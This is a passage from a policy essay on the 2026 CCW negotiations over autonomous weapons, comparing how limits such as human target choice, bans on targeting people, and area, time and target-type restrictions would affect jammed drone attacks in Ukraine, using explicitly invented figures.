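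The greater weakness is that the government controls training, military lawyers and procurement, and it can change its mind. American submariners had trained for years to spare merchant ships, but an order on the day of Pearl Harbor ended that policy. Discipline can stop a brigade from removing the approval step without permission, but it can't stop a minister from ordering every brigade to remove it. Such an order would at least have to reach the engineers who write the updates, the officials who sign them and the crews who fly the drones. The more thoroughly an army has built the limit into its routines, the more people would have to know that the government had dropped it, and any of them might reveal the change.

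## Which limits on autonomy would cost least to keep under jamming

Governments have given themselves two years to write rules on autonomous weapons. The wording of those rules will largely determine how many attacks an army has to give up to follow them when its radio links fail.

### What governments are negotiating

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to The Science Diplomat, its members agreed on 21 November 2026 that experts should draw up rules within two years, but left open whether these would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the same result as a failure by the 128 members to agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

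The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported a day before the decision that Russia was holding up the talks. ThePrint reported in March that both countries argue existing law is enough. The CCW works by consensus, so either can block a text that nearly everyone else wants. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for negotiations to begin. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States had not been among the three opponents of the 2024 resolution.

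Ukraine wasn't one of the five. Its past support for UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force doesn't commit it to any particular limit.

Negotiators can already work from a report with elements for a future agreement, which the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this description covers what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as tanks, is autonomous. The chair contrasted such a category with a group of targets that people have determined themselves, such as "a particular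 formation that the personnel identified".

The report also affirms that obeying the law requires human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favour negotiations, and says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The deletions included references to predictability and to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack.

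*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), is more concrete. It says states "should" restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It gives no figures, sets up no inspections, and leaves each state to investigate its own incidents.

### A drone 400 metres from its target

Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle as the target, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 400 metres away. At 100 km/h, the drone will reach the vehicle about 14 seconds later. Whether it may lawfully continue depends on which limit on autonomy applies.

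We can compare the limits using the earlier example of an army that launches 100 drones a day and loses contact with 30 before the pilot has picked a target. Suppose it loses contact with another 40 after the pilot has marked a target, and the other 30 stay connected until impact. If software chose targets for the 30 that lost contact early, 20 would attack soldiers on foot and ten would attack vehicles, five of them ordinary vans and pickups. These figures are invented, and they count attacks, not hits.

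| Limit | May the drone at 400 metres continue? | Attacks allowed out of 100 | Have weapons used in Ukraine already broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack after the link fails | No | 30 | Yes, routinely |
| A person chooses every target | Yes | 70 | Yes, in reported trials |
| No machine selection of people | Yes | 80 | Yes, if accounts of the 2024 test are right |
| Machine selection only within a set area, time and list of targets | Yes | 75 to nearly 100, depending on the list | Yes, if the list excludes petrol stations |
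| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | 100 | No |

### No attack after the link fails

Under the strictest limit, a drone that lost its radio link would have to turn away or destroy itself, even though a person had chosen its target moments before. The army would lose 70 of its 100 attacks, and any vehicle with a strong enough jammer would be nearly safe from radio-controlled drones. A drone would have to abandon its attack even with no jammer nearby if a hill blocked its signal during the final dive. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable could still attack as usual.

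This limit's one advantage is that an enemy can see compliance. If an army switches on its jammers and drones turn away, it has good evidence that the other side is obeying. If jammed drones keep hitting their targets, it has good reason to suspect a violation, though it would still have to rule out fibre-optic control and radios that withstood the jamming. The limit that is easiest to check is therefore also the one that would most weaken the army that keeps it. It would outlaw TFL-1 and the Russian Tyuvik, as well as missiles such as the American Javelin, which homes in by itself after launch, unless the drafters exempted them.

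Negotiators could adopt this limit by accident. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the text to keep a requirement that armies be able to deactivate or neutralise an autonomous weapon. If this meant that an operator must be able to deactivate the weapon at any moment, every attack would have to stop when jamming cut the link, because no command could reach the drone. The December 2025 draft avoids this problem by accepting a self-destruct mechanism instead. Türkiye has also stated on record that it doesn't interpret human control as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

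### A person chooses every target

The drone may finish its attack under this limit, because the pilot has already chosen the target. The law of war makes a similar distinction. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator who sends a weapon against a preselected target must first verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that if the weapon has to find a member of a category by itself, the operator can't complete that duty by switching it on, because nobody yet knows which object it will attack.

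The army gives up the 30 attacks in which the pilot never saw a target, but it may lose far fewer than 30 real hits. In the earlier calculation, where the software mistook 2% of other objects for targets, letting the machine choose after the link failed added 14 real hits and 16 wrong ones.

The case is harder if the tracker loses the marked vehicle during the last 14 seconds. If smoke hides a vehicle moving at 40 km/h for three seconds, it can travel 33 metres, so a drone that searches only that far from the last known position will usually find the right vehicle or nothing. After ten seconds the search circle has a radius of 111 metres and could include the next truck in the convoy. A drone that attacks whichever truck it finds has chosen its own target. Unless the rule caps the length of this second search, developers could extend it until the drone was in effect searching for its own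 targets.

The chair's remark about formations suggests a version of the limit that would save some of the 30 attacks. A reconnaissance crew with a good link could mark a convoy before the attack drones reached the jammed area, and each drone could then pick a truck from it. But the trucks may scatter, and the chair didn't explain how long they would still count as the formation that people identified.

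A secret breach would be hard to prove because a lawful attack with terminal guidance looks much the same. The word "capable" in the September text's definition helps a little, because a captured drone with a search mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if its pilot had always chosen the targets. Investigators therefore wouldn't need to establish what happened on a particular flight. However, the definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, and an army could still add the search mode in an update just before an offensive.

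The ordinary use of terminal guidance in Ukraine would comply with the limit. The test near Chasiv Yar and the Crimean strikes would break it if the accounts are accurate. The Zaporizhzhia strike would also break it if the drone chose among several objects at the petrol station.

### No machine selection of people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or built to look for people. The wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for such a ban. The expert group's July draft did not contain one.

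The case for barring autonomous weapons from targeting people is that a camera can't show whether a person is a lawful target. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that even detecting a gun isn't enough. The ICRC adds that soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are protected, and it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which machines could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

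Our drone may continue, since a person chose its target. A drone that had lost its link earlier could still look for a vehicle, even though the soldiers inside might die, because the limit covers what the software searches for, not who gets killed. In the example, the army keeps 80 attacks, but it would keep fewer where the enemy hides its vehicles and moves on foot, as both armies often do near the front. Motorcycles would also be a problem, because a camera rarely sees one moving without its rider.

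Code is poor evidence of a breach, because software that has to avoid people must also recognise them. A drone with no antenna or cable that hits a moving soldier in an open field is much better evidence, because no pilot was steering it and stored coordinates couldn't have followed the soldier.

If Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test is right, the ten drones would have broken a ban on targeting people. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia probably wouldn't have, because its software was searching for objects such as propane tanks. Such a ban therefore does little to protect civilians near a targeted object.

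### Limits on area, time and type of target

Militaries have used autonomous weapons under limits of this kind for decades. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) notes that older autonomous weapons worked only against certain targets and within a limited area and period. Sari gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships from missiles and aircraft since 1980, usually with few civilians nearby.

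A commander might let drones select their own targets only inside a square 2 km on each side, for 20 minutes, and only among tanks, guns and radars. The time limit matters because the risk of a mistake grows with time. If one civilian vehicle passes every ten minutes and the software mistakes 2% of them for targets, a drone that searches for 20 minutes has about a 4% chance of selecting a civilian vehicle. A drone that waits by the road for four hours has a 38% chance, if nothing else sets it off first.

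Jamming makes an area limit more restrictive because it also disrupts satellite navigation. If a drone's estimate of its position can be off by 200 metres, the drone has to stay 200 metres inside the boundary, which shrinks the usable part of a square 2 kilometres on each side from 4 square kilometres to 2.56. With image-based navigation accurate to 50 metres, the usable area shrinks by only about 10%.

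Restricting the types of target has a larger effect. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it may be full of civilians by the time the drone arrives. In the example, drones could complete only five of the 30 attacks that lost their link early, because the other 25 would have hit soldiers, vans or pickups. The limit would therefore do little to offset jamming in the infantry fighting. It might allow nearly all attacks farther behind the front, where an army looks for air defences and artillery.

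Our drone may continue if the restriction covers only targets chosen by software. The ICRC's wording would cover any use of an autonomous weapon, and the September text defines such weapons by what they can do. Read literally, the two together would bar a pilot from attacking a pickup full of ammunition with a drone that had an unused search mode. The drafters could avoid this by applying the list only to attacks in which software chooses the target.

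Breaches of the target list are easier to see than breaches of a rule about who chooses the target, because a burnt bus is visible whether a person or software chose it. The attacking army could say that a pilot chose the bus, but it would then be admitting that a person attacked what looks like a civilian object. An area limit is harder to check unless the army records the boundaries before launch and later discloses them.

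The Chasiv Yar drones reportedly stayed within a given area but attacked anything they found there. The Molniya's apparent target, a petrol station in a city, would not be on any list of objects that are military by nature.

### Human control of nuclear launch

A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would not weaken the drone army. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle in 2024. In 2025 the UN General Assembly considered a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

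Nuclear planners have long had to prepare for lost communications. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, so the decision passes to a person on board. A small drone has no one on board to take over. Other states probably couldn't detect a secretly automated launch system before it was used, but a government has strong reasons of its own not to let software decide to launch. Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people would not restrain any weapon now used in Ukraine.

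### Whether a cheap limit restrains anything

Armies readily give up what they didn't want, as many did with blinding lasers. Parts of the UN text are open to the objection that they require little more than this. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) noted in January that the draft's first five paragraphs of prohibitions and rules largely repeated existing law. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. A treaty that added no obligations would easily survive jamming, because armies would have nothing new to give up. The area limit is similarly weak without figures, because a commander could draw the boundary around a whole province and set the time limit at a month.

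An attack can do civilians great harm but have little military value. Letting drones hunt for propane tanks in a city does little to help Russian troops at the front, so a ban would hardly weaken them, and it could save people at petrol stations. German submariners likewise gave up little military advantage by not shooting at survivors in the water, and they mostly kept to that rule.

So the objection works much better against general promises to obey the law than against a short list of permitted targets. It also has some force for people who think that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, since the limits that sacrifice fewer attacks would let a drone choose a truck with a driver in it. Those people would have to defend requiring a human to choose every target, which means losing 30 attacks in the example. As recognition software improves, an army barred from using it against infantry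 will also give up more.

### Writing a limit for wartime

If the new rules become a CCW protocol, a member that wants to leave will have to give a year's notice under the convention's terms. If it is at war when the year ends, it will stay bound until the war is over, much as under the mine ban treaty.

Another clause partly addresses the complaint that the attacker can ignore a limit. Members of a protocol must follow it towards each other, but they have to follow it towards a state that hasn't joined only if that state accepts and applies the rules. If Russia stayed out, Ukraine could join without being bound in a war against Russia. The clause wouldn't help Ukraine if Russia joined and cheated in secret.

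Drafters could also separate the rules that a state may suspend from those it may not. General treaty law lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A protocol might therefore keep the target list and the ban on hunting people in force throughout a war, while letting a government suspend the rule that a person must choose each tank or radar. The government would have to announce the suspension publicly and renew it every six months. Short suspensions limit the damage from a false alarm but also deter less, as the repeated game showed. A government could still prefer to change its software quietly, but the option to suspend the rule openly would at least give its officers and suppliers an alternative to lying.

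Logs are more useful for checking a limit that requires the pilot to choose the target before the link fails. If the link fails at 400 metres, the pilot's ground station already has the picture of the marked vehicle and the time of the decision. Anything the drone records afterwards is probably destroyed with it. If the drone picks the target after losing contact, no picture of that target may survive. An army that allows this would need to record the software version, the target list, the area and the time limit before launch. The September text dropped traceability, which makes it harder to demand such records of other states, but a defence ministry could still require them of its own brigades.

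Governments can also publish their rules without waiting for a treaty, as the United States has done. Ukraine could publish the exact wording of its internal instruction without giving up any attacks, and its brigades and suppliers would then know whether a drone that has lost its link may select a truck as a target.
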